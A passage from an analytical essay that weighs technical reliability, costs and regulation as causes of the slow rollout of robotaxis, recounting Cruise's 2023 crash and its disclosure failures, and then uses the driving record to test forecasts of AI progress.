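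A company that has reached four nines should ignore the money it has spent and compare the cost of the fifth nine with the value of the finished business. But it doesn't know how much that nine will cost or whether a competitor will get there first.

### The money and the exits

Google spent $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from 2009 to 2015, according to court documents from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. Karpathy took his perfect ride during that period. Waymo has raised about $27 billion by selling shares since 2020, by EVMagz's count, and has also begun to borrow.

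| Date | Amount Waymo raised | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $3 billion | Shares |
| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | Shares |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Shares |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | Shares |
| October 2026 | $5 billion | Loan |

Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and others in 2024, according to Heinzl and Ludlow's *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others* (2024). The 2026 share sale valued the company at $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet was to contribute $13 billion of the $16 billion raised, so outside investors may have supplied only about $3 billion.

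Waymo raised well over half of its equity funding more than five years after it opened its driverless service in Phoenix. Much of that money pays for cars, depots and expansion into new cities, so we can't tell from these sums whether later nines of reliability cost more than earlier ones.

Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's losses separately, but its Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $4.1 billion in 2023 and $4.4 billion in 2024. Hong reported that the division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, while its revenue grew by only 8%.

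Several other companies spent billions and then stopped.

| Programme | What happened | Date | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber sold it to Aurora and invested $400 million in the buyer | December 2020 | Investors had valued it at $7.25 billion in 2019 |
| Lyft's self-driving unit | Lyft sold it to Toyota | April 2021 | $550 million sale price |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen closed it | October 2022 | $3.6 billion committed by the two owners |
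| Apple's car project | Apple cancelled it | February 2024 | More than $10 billion, according to press reports |
| Cruise | General Motors (GM) stopped funding robotaxis | December 2024 | More than $10 billion spent by GM |

Waymo, Cruise, Apple and Argo together account for more than $50 billion. The industry's total must be considerably higher, because that figure leaves out Uber, Tesla, the Chinese companies and most of what Alphabet spent before 2020.

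Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the company closed Argo because profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved its work to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

Waymo took 12 years to get from Karpathy's ride to service in 15 cities, and its owner kept funding it throughout. Most of its early American competitors gave up before finishing, so there is no average time for the industry.

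### Cruise

Cruise came closest to matching Waymo. GM bought the company in 2016, and by 2021 investors valued it at about $30 billion. That year, GM predicted Cruise could earn $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030.

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and with about 30 cars. On 10 August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the city at any hour. By then, Cruise had about 400 cars in San Francisco and was expanding in Texas and Arizona. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet in the city at the DMV's request.

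On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

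Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA. They planned to play the full video without explaining it, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw only the part that ended with the car's first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

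The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operation everywhere. Vogt resigned as chief executive in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that employees had set out to deceive them. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and paid $500,000.

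Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with humans at the wheel. GM ended its funding on 10 December that year, citing the time and money needed to grow the business and the increasing competition. It moved Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance.

The technical failure was serious but fixable. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep a car stationary after such a crash. But the fault was part of a wider pattern, since Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's in their early San Francisco service. Cruise probably needed more engineering before expanding so fast.

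The company's conduct made the technical failure much more damaging. Regulators who can't trust a company's account of a crash have little reason to trust its account of the repair. An accident alone doesn't have to end a programme. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber was testing on public roads again by December, though in another state and with people at the wheel.

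GM's unwillingness to keep funding Cruise best explains the final closure. GM reported a loss of $2.7 billion on Cruise for 2023, equal to more than a fifth of its adjusted operating profit. By comparison, Alphabet's Other Bets loss in the third quarter of 2026 was equal to 5% of Alphabet's operating income. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo with no comparable accident or deception, so an owner's reluctance to keep paying can be enough to end a program. The accident and Cruise's handling of it probably brought GM's decision forward by cutting off revenue and giving Waymo more than a year's lead.

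### What one robotaxi earns

No operator publishes a full account of what one car earns and costs, but the available figures give a rough picture for a Waymo Jaguar. Morgan Stanley put the cost of each car at about $200,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, cites an average Waymo fare of $19.69 in a Bay Area price comparison. Each car gave about 19 rides a day in spring 2026.

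| Item | Dollars per car per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 374 | 19 rides at $19.69 |
| Vehicle and sensors | −110 | $200,000 spread over five years |
| Remote staff | −17 | Waymo's staffing in February 2026, at $30 an hour |
| Cleaning and plugging in | −30 | One hour of depot work, assumed |
| Electricity | −19 | 190 miles at 0.5 kWh per mile and 20 cents per kWh, assumed |
| Left over | 198 | |

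The $198 a day has to cover insurance, repairs, depot rent, roadside crews and customer support. Even if it were all profit, each car would contribute $72,000 a year, and Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 would contribute $290 million. At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet's Other Bets division loses more than that in two weeks. Unless most of the loss comes from the division's other ventures, engineers, computing and preparing new cities must therefore cost far more than running the existing cars.

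The number of rides matters as much as the price of the car. om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) gives a higher figure of 25 trips a day, averaging about 15 minutes each. At that rate, a car would take in $492 a day in fares but still carry passengers for only about six hours.

Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's Ojai van costs about $125,000. At that price, it would save $41 a day over five years, about as much as two extra rides would bring in. The Next Web gives a reported price of $38,000 for the bare vehicle and an expected cost of under $20,000 for the driving hardware, which together come to less than half of Morgan Stanley's estimate. Rallies estimates $75,000. Installation, import duties and different accounting could all explain part of the gap. Waymo had only about 300 of the vans in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews (2026).

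Competition could remove the surplus. In the price comparison, Uber's average fare was $17.47 and Tesla's was $8.17. At Tesla's price, 19 rides would bring in $155, less than the $176 of daily costs in the table. Tesla's cars cost much less than a Jaguar, although those in the Bay Area still had human drivers.

Waymo plans to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, partly with the money it borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Another 16,000 vans would cost $2 billion at $125,000 each, or $3.2 billion at the Jaguar's price.

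The loan is expensive. Waymo pays 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Dina (2026) in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. That margin alone comes to about $263 million a year, which would use up nearly all of the $290 million in the sketch. Octus, a credit news service, quoted a source in the early loan talks who described Waymo as EBITDA-negative, meaning that it loses money even before counting interest, tax and the declining value of its cars.

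### Empty miles

A robotaxi earns nothing while driving to its next passenger, a charger or a busier district. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider on board in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Waymo drove 18% more miles than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides.

Including empty miles, Waymo's cars drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, up from 1.70 a quarter earlier. This raised the driving cost per passenger mile by 13%. The average ride covered 4.25 miles and required 8.2 miles of driving. At a fare of $19.69, Waymo would earn $2.41 per mile driven, compared with $4.63 per mile with a passenger.

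Empty cars also need remote assistance. Stops per mile were the same in both quarters, so stops increased with miles driven, not with rides. If stops are equally common per mile with and without riders, nearly half involved an empty car.

Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the pause in freeway driving left them badly distributed. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%, which fits all three explanations. The increase may be temporary, and not all empty driving is a cost of automation, since human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares. But if a company adds 16,000 cars faster than it finds riders for them, empty driving will increase further.

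### Cheaper cars in China

Chinese operators spend far less on each vehicle. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service, announced in 2024 that its RT6 robotaxi would cost about 204,600 yuan, or $28,000. Spread over five years, that price comes to $15 a day, compared with $110 for the Jaguar. Pony AI, which had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, has cut the cost of parts for the latest generation of its driving system by 70%.

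Chinese robotaxi companies need cheap cars because their fares are low. Pony AI's latest cars in Guangzhou each took in 299 yuan (about $42) a day from 23 orders, or 13 yuan (less than $2) per ride, according to Briefly's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*. A $200,000 Jaguar could never pay for itself at those prices, however reliable its software was.

Pony AI says its cars in Guangzhou broke even at that level. This counts the costs of running a car in that city, but not head-office research or the expense of opening in other cities. The Guangzhou figure is an average over only two weeks in November 2025. Pony AI has since reported breaking even in Shenzhen too, where each car took in 338 yuan a day, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

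Safety has begun to reduce the cost of insurance. When Pony AI renewed its policy in 2026, its premium per car fell to about 40% of that of a human-driven taxi, from about 50% the year before, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Unlike most safety claims by operators, this one reflects a price an insurer agreed to.

Pony AI as a whole still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $44.6 million and its operating loss was $68.7 million, slightly smaller than a year earlier. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services and products, was only $7.9 million, while research and overheads cost $76.6 million. With the same margin and no increase in those costs, it would need almost ten times its present revenue to break even. Part of its robotaxi revenue also comes from delivering cars to partners, which may slow once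 those partners have their fleets.

WeRide, which had more than 1,800 robotaxis by the end of July, is also growing at a loss. 吴 reported that the company's third-quarter revenue rose 88% to 322 million yuan, and that almost half came from outside China, where its margins are higher. Pony AI is also expanding into European cities with higher fares. Baidu's service covered 30 cities by October, but Baidu did not report a separate profit for it in its 2025 accounts.

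No operator has yet shown that its whole robotaxi business is profitable. The best evidence that a driverless car can cover its own running costs comes from Pony AI's operations in two cities, which depend more on cheap vehicles than on exceptional reliability. Waymo's cars may also cover their running costs at San Francisco fares, but the company hasn't published the accounts that would prove it.

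## Technical difficulty against regulation and public acceptance

A company with a reliable driverless car and enough money still needs permission to carry passengers, but waiting for permission does not appear to have been the main cause of the delay. If it had been, the states that gave permission early would have had widespread driverless service years before the states that held back. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, yet San Francisco had a service open to everyone nine months before Austin did.

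### Who gives permission

Traditionally, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and cities manage their streets, as Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) explains. A driverless car is both vehicle and driver, so these responsibilities overlap.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a driving system before it goes on the road. Federal standards are written for cars with steering wheels and pedals. Waymo's cars have both and need no exemption, but Zoox's have neither, so Zoox had to apply for one. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted it, allowing Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years (Fischer, *Green Lights and Red Flags*, 2026). The agency is also rewriting its standards so that companies may no longer need such exemptions. Its main power over cars already on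 the road is the recall, which obliges a company to repair a fault but usually leaves its cars in service until the repair is made.

In California, the DMV decides whether a company may test or deploy cars without drivers, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. Arizona mainly requires a written statement that the cars meet certain conditions. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A 2025 law then gave the state's motor vehicle department the power to authorise and suspend commercial services, The Austin Chronicle reported.

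### Did permissive states get service first?

| State | When it allowed driverless cars | When Waymo opened driverless rides to everyone in a first city | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No ban; formal conditions from March 2018 | October 2020 | 2½ years |
| Texas | September 2017 | March 2025 | 7½ years |
| Florida | July 2019 | 2026 | At least 6½ years |
| California | April 2018 for tests; August 2023 for paid rides across San Francisco at any hour | June 2024 | 6 years from the first date, 10 months from the second |

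Only Arizona fits the theory that regulation was what slowed self-driving cars, and its early service covered part of one metropolitan area. In Houston, Waymo opened to everyone on 20 August 2026, almost nine years after Texas law allowed driverless service.

Waymo's late arrival in Houston does not prove that it couldn't have driven there sooner, because it had a limited number of cars and sent them first to the cities where it expected to benefit most. But its competitors were also free to open in Texas, and none built a large driverless service there before Waymo did.

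Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. If American rules had been holding back a finished technology, it should have appeared first somewhere more welcoming. Chinese city governments have actively promoted robotaxis, but Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with nobody at the wheel in August 2022, almost two years after Waymo's public launch in Phoenix. Japan legalised level 4 driving in April 2023, but in June 2026 Waymo was still expanding into Tokyo.

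Britain is a better example of law arriving late. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, with the full system due in 2027, and the government later brought forward a scheme for pilot services. Waymo announced its plans for London only in October 2025, so the lack of permits has probably delayed it by months rather than years. However, it may have chosen London late because the law was not ready.

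### How long companies waited for approval

Application dates measure the delay more directly.

| Permission | Asked for | Granted | Wait | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing in California | April 2018 | October 2018 | 6 months | Began driverless rides for employees in San Francisco in March 2022 |
| Paid driverless rides across San Francisco | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months | Opened to everyone in June 2024 |
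| Paid driverless rides in Los Angeles | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks | Opened to everyone in November 2024 |

Waymo waited a total of about 16 months for these three approvals. The time from each approval to the step in the last column adds up to about five years. These totals are rough because Waymo kept working while it waited and could time its applications to when it expected to be ready. Still, for most of this period, Waymo already held a permit it was not yet fully using.

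California's regulators caused some delay. The state required a safety driver in every test car until April 2018, five months after Waymo had begun driving without one in Arizona. In 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission twice postponed its vote on expanding paid robotaxi service in San Francisco, for a total of six weeks, while city officials complained that the cars got in the way of fire crews.

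Federal permission has mattered more for cars without manual controls. Zoox began giving free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, more than ten months before NHTSA allowed it to operate commercially.

### Where driverless service is still barred

By April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment of driverless cars, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*. Waymo's 15 cities are in eight states, so at least 18 states allow driverless cars but do not yet have its service. However, several of the country's largest taxi markets are closed to driverless cars. New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey require a human behind the wheel, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*

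New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later because, her office said, "the support was not there" (Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*, 2026). Waymo's permits to test in New York City expired on 31 March. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, wrote that Waymo was absent from the city for political rather than technical reasons. Politics was certainly the first obstacle, but Waymo had tested only eight cars there, all with safety drivers, which is far too little to show that it could already run a driverless service in Manhattan.

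*Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that an Illinois bill for a pilot programme was still in a House committee in mid-November, and that people were still driving the Waymos mapping Chicago. A New Jersey bill would require cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor, which would exclude Tesla's robotaxis. A legislature can therefore settle the argument over sensors before there is enough crash data to do so.

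Washington, D.C., is the clearest case of a delay with a non-technical cause. The law required the city's transport department to report by autumn 2022 on how to deploy driverless cars safely, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department missed the deadline by years and never opened applications for driverless testing (Masley, *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*). In 2025, Waymo said it would be ready in 2026 if the law allowed (The 51st, *What's the deal with self-driving cars in D.C.?*).

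Three D.C. council members introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have let services start on 1 January 2028. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the terms as $6 million in fees for a three-year permit, a tax of 15 cents a mile and an initial limit of 200 cars. For a company with 200 cars, the fees come to $27 per car per day, and the tax on 190 miles a day adds $29. Together, these charges would use up more than a quarter of the $198 a day left over in the earlier estimate for a Waymo Jaguar.

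Applicants would also have had to drive 250,000 test miles in the city, a requirement that California has adopted too. Such a test delays a company but proves little about safety. By the rule of three, driving that distance without an injury crash excludes only injury crash rates above 12 per million miles, which is more than three times Waymo's human benchmark.

A revised version of Washington, DC's robotaxi bill, dated 9 November, would have given ride-hailing drivers the right to organise (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A council committee voted the bill down three days later (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

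### Unions, public opinion and vandalism

Organised drivers have been the most effective opponents. The Teamsters union helped defeat bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington state in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless services after meeting labour leaders, including some from a union that represents 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

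The unions' main argument is that driverless cars take work from drivers, an objection that does not depend on how well the cars drive. SEIU, a service workers' union, estimates that each driverless car replaces about four jobs. A Waymo car gave roughly 130 rides a week in spring 2026, or about 33 for each of four drivers. The estimate is therefore plausible for part-time drivers but too high for full-time ones. Better software would strengthen the objection, since a more useful robotaxi would take more work from drivers.

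Companies also lobby against one another. Axios reported that Uber wants laws requiring networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. A drivers' group that Uber backs joined the opposition to Hochul's plan, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026).

National surveys show that most Americans are wary of self-driving cars. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of adults said widespread use of driverless passenger vehicles would be bad for society, 26% said it would be good and 29% were not sure. The survey also found that 63% would not ride in one if they had the opportunity. AAA, the motoring organisation, regularly asks American drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it or would be afraid to.

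| AAA survey | Would trust it | Afraid | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| 2023 | 9% | 68% | 23% |
| 2025 | 13% | 61% | 26% |

Drivers were slightly more afraid of self-driving cars in 2025 than in 2021, although far more people could ride in one by then. This fear did not stop Waymo's growth, because a taxi service needs only a minority of residents as customers, but it matters more when legislators vote.

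In San Francisco, by contrast, support for robotaxis among voters rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group. Waymo opened to everone in the city during that period. Familiarity probably helped, but the polls can't show that riding changed anyone's mind, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. A good test would survey the same people before and after their first ride.

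Hostility has sometimes turned violent. In the two years to December 2018, people in Chandler attacked Waymo's vans at least 21 times, slashing tyres and throwing stones. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. These attacks destroyed cars and led to local pauses in service, but Waymo did not lose a permit because of them.

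### Blocked ambulances

Police, fire and ambulance crews have more influence than vandals over whether self-driving cars are allowed to operate. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in Austin and blocked an ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call about a mass shooting. The ambulance took another route. According to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. A police officer eventually got in and drove it away.

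Firefighters then set up a corridor for ambulances nearby and found four or five Waymos lined up at an intersection, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote staff. City officials expected the company to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the zone it set up that night was much smaller.

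The city's ambulance service said the blockage had no significant effect on patients' care, but officials were more worried about the pattern of problems with driverless cars. An Austin police lieutenant told the council that the cars had struggled to follow people directing traffic since July 2023, and that they obeyed traffic signals more reliably than they obeyed officers. In October 2025, a Waymo had backed over a fire hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

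Waymo has worked for years to reduce its cars' interference with emergency responders. By December 2024 it had trained more than 15,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, according to Waymo (2024). But even with training, responders still have to handle the cars themselves. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count of at least six cases through March in which responders had to take control of a Waymo. In late May a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

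On 8 July, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking crews or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the defence that emergencies are edge cases. The agency told companies to focus on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

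The letter named no company and set no standard or penalty, and Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation. Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from California, introduced a bill that would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and obey an order to avoid an area within two minutes. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

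Morrison's point about edge cases shows a limit of counting nines per mile. Emergency scenes are rare for any one car but happen daily in a large city. Suppose a fleet obstructs an emergency crew once per million miles, which is six nines per mile. At 4 million miles a week, it would still cause about 200 obstructions a year. If Waymo expands its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027, as it plans, it will need another 0.7 nines to keep that number from rising. Residents and officials notice the number of incidents, so a company can lose support even if its rate per mile improves.

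A company can also lose permission to operate on some roads over incidents that injure nobody. Waymo was banned from California's freeways in November 2026 after such incidents, despite its low injury rate on city streets.

### Which explanation fits which years?

Technical limits explain nearly all of the delay before October 2020. Until late 2017 no company was ready to offer a service without drivers, so laws requiring drivers caused little delay. Waymo then took 35 months to go from its first cars with no one in the driver's seat, in Chandler, to a service open to the public, even though Arizona put almost no obstacles in its way.

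Waiting for regulatory approval caused some of the delay in California between 2021 and 2024, but other causes mattered more. In San Francisco, expanding the service from the first selected riders to everyone took about three years, of which the wait for the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) accounts for at most eight months. In Texas and Florida, where companies needed no comparable approval, the delay came from the technology and from companies' decisions about where to spend money and send cars.

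Since 2025, whether technical difficulty or regulation holds back self-driving cars has depended on the place. In New York, Boston and Washington, D.C., the immediate barrier is legal permission, though Waymo has yet to prove itself through a snowy winter. Regulation can't explain why there is no service in the 18 or more states that already allow it. On California's freeways the barrier is both technical and regulatory, since regulators withdrew permission because the cars kept failing.

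Public tolerance also affected how long the seemingly technical work took. Waymo could have removed its drivers sooner by accepting more crashes, but it would have risked a suspension like Cruise's. The number of nines a driverless car needs depends partly on how many failures the public will forgive, and Waymo had to aim for a standard that was not set in law.

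## How self-driving has been used to forecast AI

Since at least 2019, people who expect AI to take over human work slowly have used self-driving cars as their main example. Written out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-driving cars gave near-perfect demonstrations years before companies could offer driverless rides in many cities.
2. Most of that time went on removing rare failures, not on problems peculiar to cars.
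3. AI agents are now at the demonstration stage, and much of the work companies want them to do needs similar reliability.
4. Developers will remove agents' rare failures about as slowly as they removed those of cars.
5. Businesses will therefore wait something like a decade before they can leave such work to agents unsupervised.

The driving record supports step 1. It also gives some support to step 2, because permits caused only a small part of the delay. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about agents, so evidence about cars cannot establish them.

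### Who has used the argument

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, can't arrive before self-driving does, because an AGI would have to be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off. In his talks, Brooks was giving 2300 as the date for AGI.

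The argument is valid if AGI must include driving, but it doesn't apply to jobs that don't involve driving. An AI model could do a programmer's job without being able to drive. Brooks also used an estimate of how long self-driving cars would take to spread, which includes the time to build them and persuade people to use them. Machines could be able to drive decades before they replaced every human driver. A commenter pointed out that Urmson expected small driverless services within five years, and that his 30 to 50 years covered only the phase-in. Brooks replied that Urmson meant cars that could drive anywhere.

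In a January 2024 essay, Karpathy used driving as a case study for AGI, mainly to describe what the transition would look like. Software first took over parts of driving under human supervision, then drove alone in a few places. There it removed the driver's job and created new ones, such as remote assistance. On this reading, the precedent supports a forecast that automation will be gradual, which is a weaker claim than that it will be late.

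In January 2025, Lee, who had believed in Waymo's plan for 62,000 minivans, wrote that the mood of the AI industry resembled that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In an article for Understanding AI that October, he largely agreed with Karpathy's interview and compared AI to electric motors. Manufacturers could buy the motors from the 1880s but did not use them widely until the 1920s, because they first had to redesign their factories. Lee expects companies to take years to reorganise around AI, and whole economies perhaps decades. This kind of delay has little to do with the march of nines, since the motors already worked.

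Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful version of this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In their account, better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software again. Progress was slow because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. They call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and expect agents to face it too, even in jobs such as booking travel, where mistakes are less serious than on the road but still matter. They also expect agents to need separate rounds of learning in each industry, and sometimes in each company, because organisations don't write down much of what their staff know.

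In July 2026, Narayanan still defended this framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but he made a large exception for anything that broke the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

Yarrow Bouchard went furthest, in an essay of late 2025 that relied heavily on Karpathy's interview. Bouchard argued that self-driving was neither solved nor close to solved, and that this had no plausible explanation if AGI was imminent. Bouchard also argued that deep learning still handled rare cases badly, so AI would not replace skilled office workers within five to ten years. One premise has held up poorly. Bouchard thought Tesla had shown that more data would not produce a general driving system, and that Waymo's prospects looked poor. Within about a year, Tesla had carried passengers without a supervisor in the car, and Waymo was in 15 cities.

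### Scoring the driving forecasts

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Tesla first carried passengers without a monitor in January 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019: a million Teslas that nobody needs to watch in 2020 | None in 2020, and roughly 1,300 robotaxis by December 2026 |
| Brooks, May 2019: no driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020 | Correct |
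| Urmson, 2019: small driverless services within five years | Correct |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of vehicles within five years | Far too high, since even Waymo had only about 4,500 in late 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, 2016: 60% chance of driverless rides in ten US cities by July 2023 | One city at most by his count, and more than ten by August 2026 |

In 2019, Musk promised that by 2020 there would be a million cars with the hardware and software needed to serve as robotaxis, which owners could in principle have hired out. The promise is usually remembered as a million robotaxis by 2020, and it failed under either interpretation.

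Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he talked to disagreed. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. By 2018 he had lowered his estimate to under 50%. When the deadline came, he thought only Phoenix might qualify and accepted that he had lost.

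Most people he consulted in 2016 thought 50% odds were too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars called those odds crazy. This contradicts the common story that everyone in the field was very optimistic. He attributes the industry's reputation for optimism largely to Musk, vague headlines and high valuations, which investors could justify even if they saw only a modest chance of success.

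After losing his bets, Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was larger than it looked from outside, and he now trusts sceptics somewhat more. But he thinks he should have said 30–40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The arithmetic supports this modest update. A forecaster who gave the event a 60% chance gave failure 40%, and one who gave it 30% gave failure 70%, so the failure favours the second forecaster by only 70 to 40. If the two seemed equally reliable beforehand, the chance that the second had the better model rises from 50% to 64%. Christiano's dozen bets add little to this evidence, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

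In July 2023 he guessed that ten of the 50 largest cities would have a self-driving service in about two and a half years, around January 2026. That was a good forecast. Waymo was serving 11 cities by August 2026, though some may fall outside the 50 largest.

The sceptics made mistakes too. Brooks thought capable self-driving cars would probably need changes to roads and communication between vehicles. Within months of his essay, Waymo was carrying selected customers on ordinary streets without safety drivers. In early 2021 Brooks noted, fairly, that his predicted dates had once seemed gloomy but now looked obvious. But in January 2024, after California had suspended Cruise, he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Five months later, Waymo opened to everyone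 in San Francisco.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) repeats a forecast that, in the ten years to 2036, only Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving succeeds in America. By November 2026, Tesla had more driverless vehicles registered in Texas than Waymo did. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, but "no one else matters" already looks too strong.

### AI forecasts missed in the other direction

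Forecasts for self-driving cars were too optimistic, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent AI forecasts and found that they underestimated progress. This suggests that driving is not a good guide to AI forecasts in general. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, made some of the largest underestimates. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress.

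| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
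| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low. One reason he gives resembles the arithmetic of nines. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as a gain of two points.

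The most aggressive forecasts still predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI takes over coding and becomes superhuman during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 to 18 months. According to Todd, company leaders were also too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

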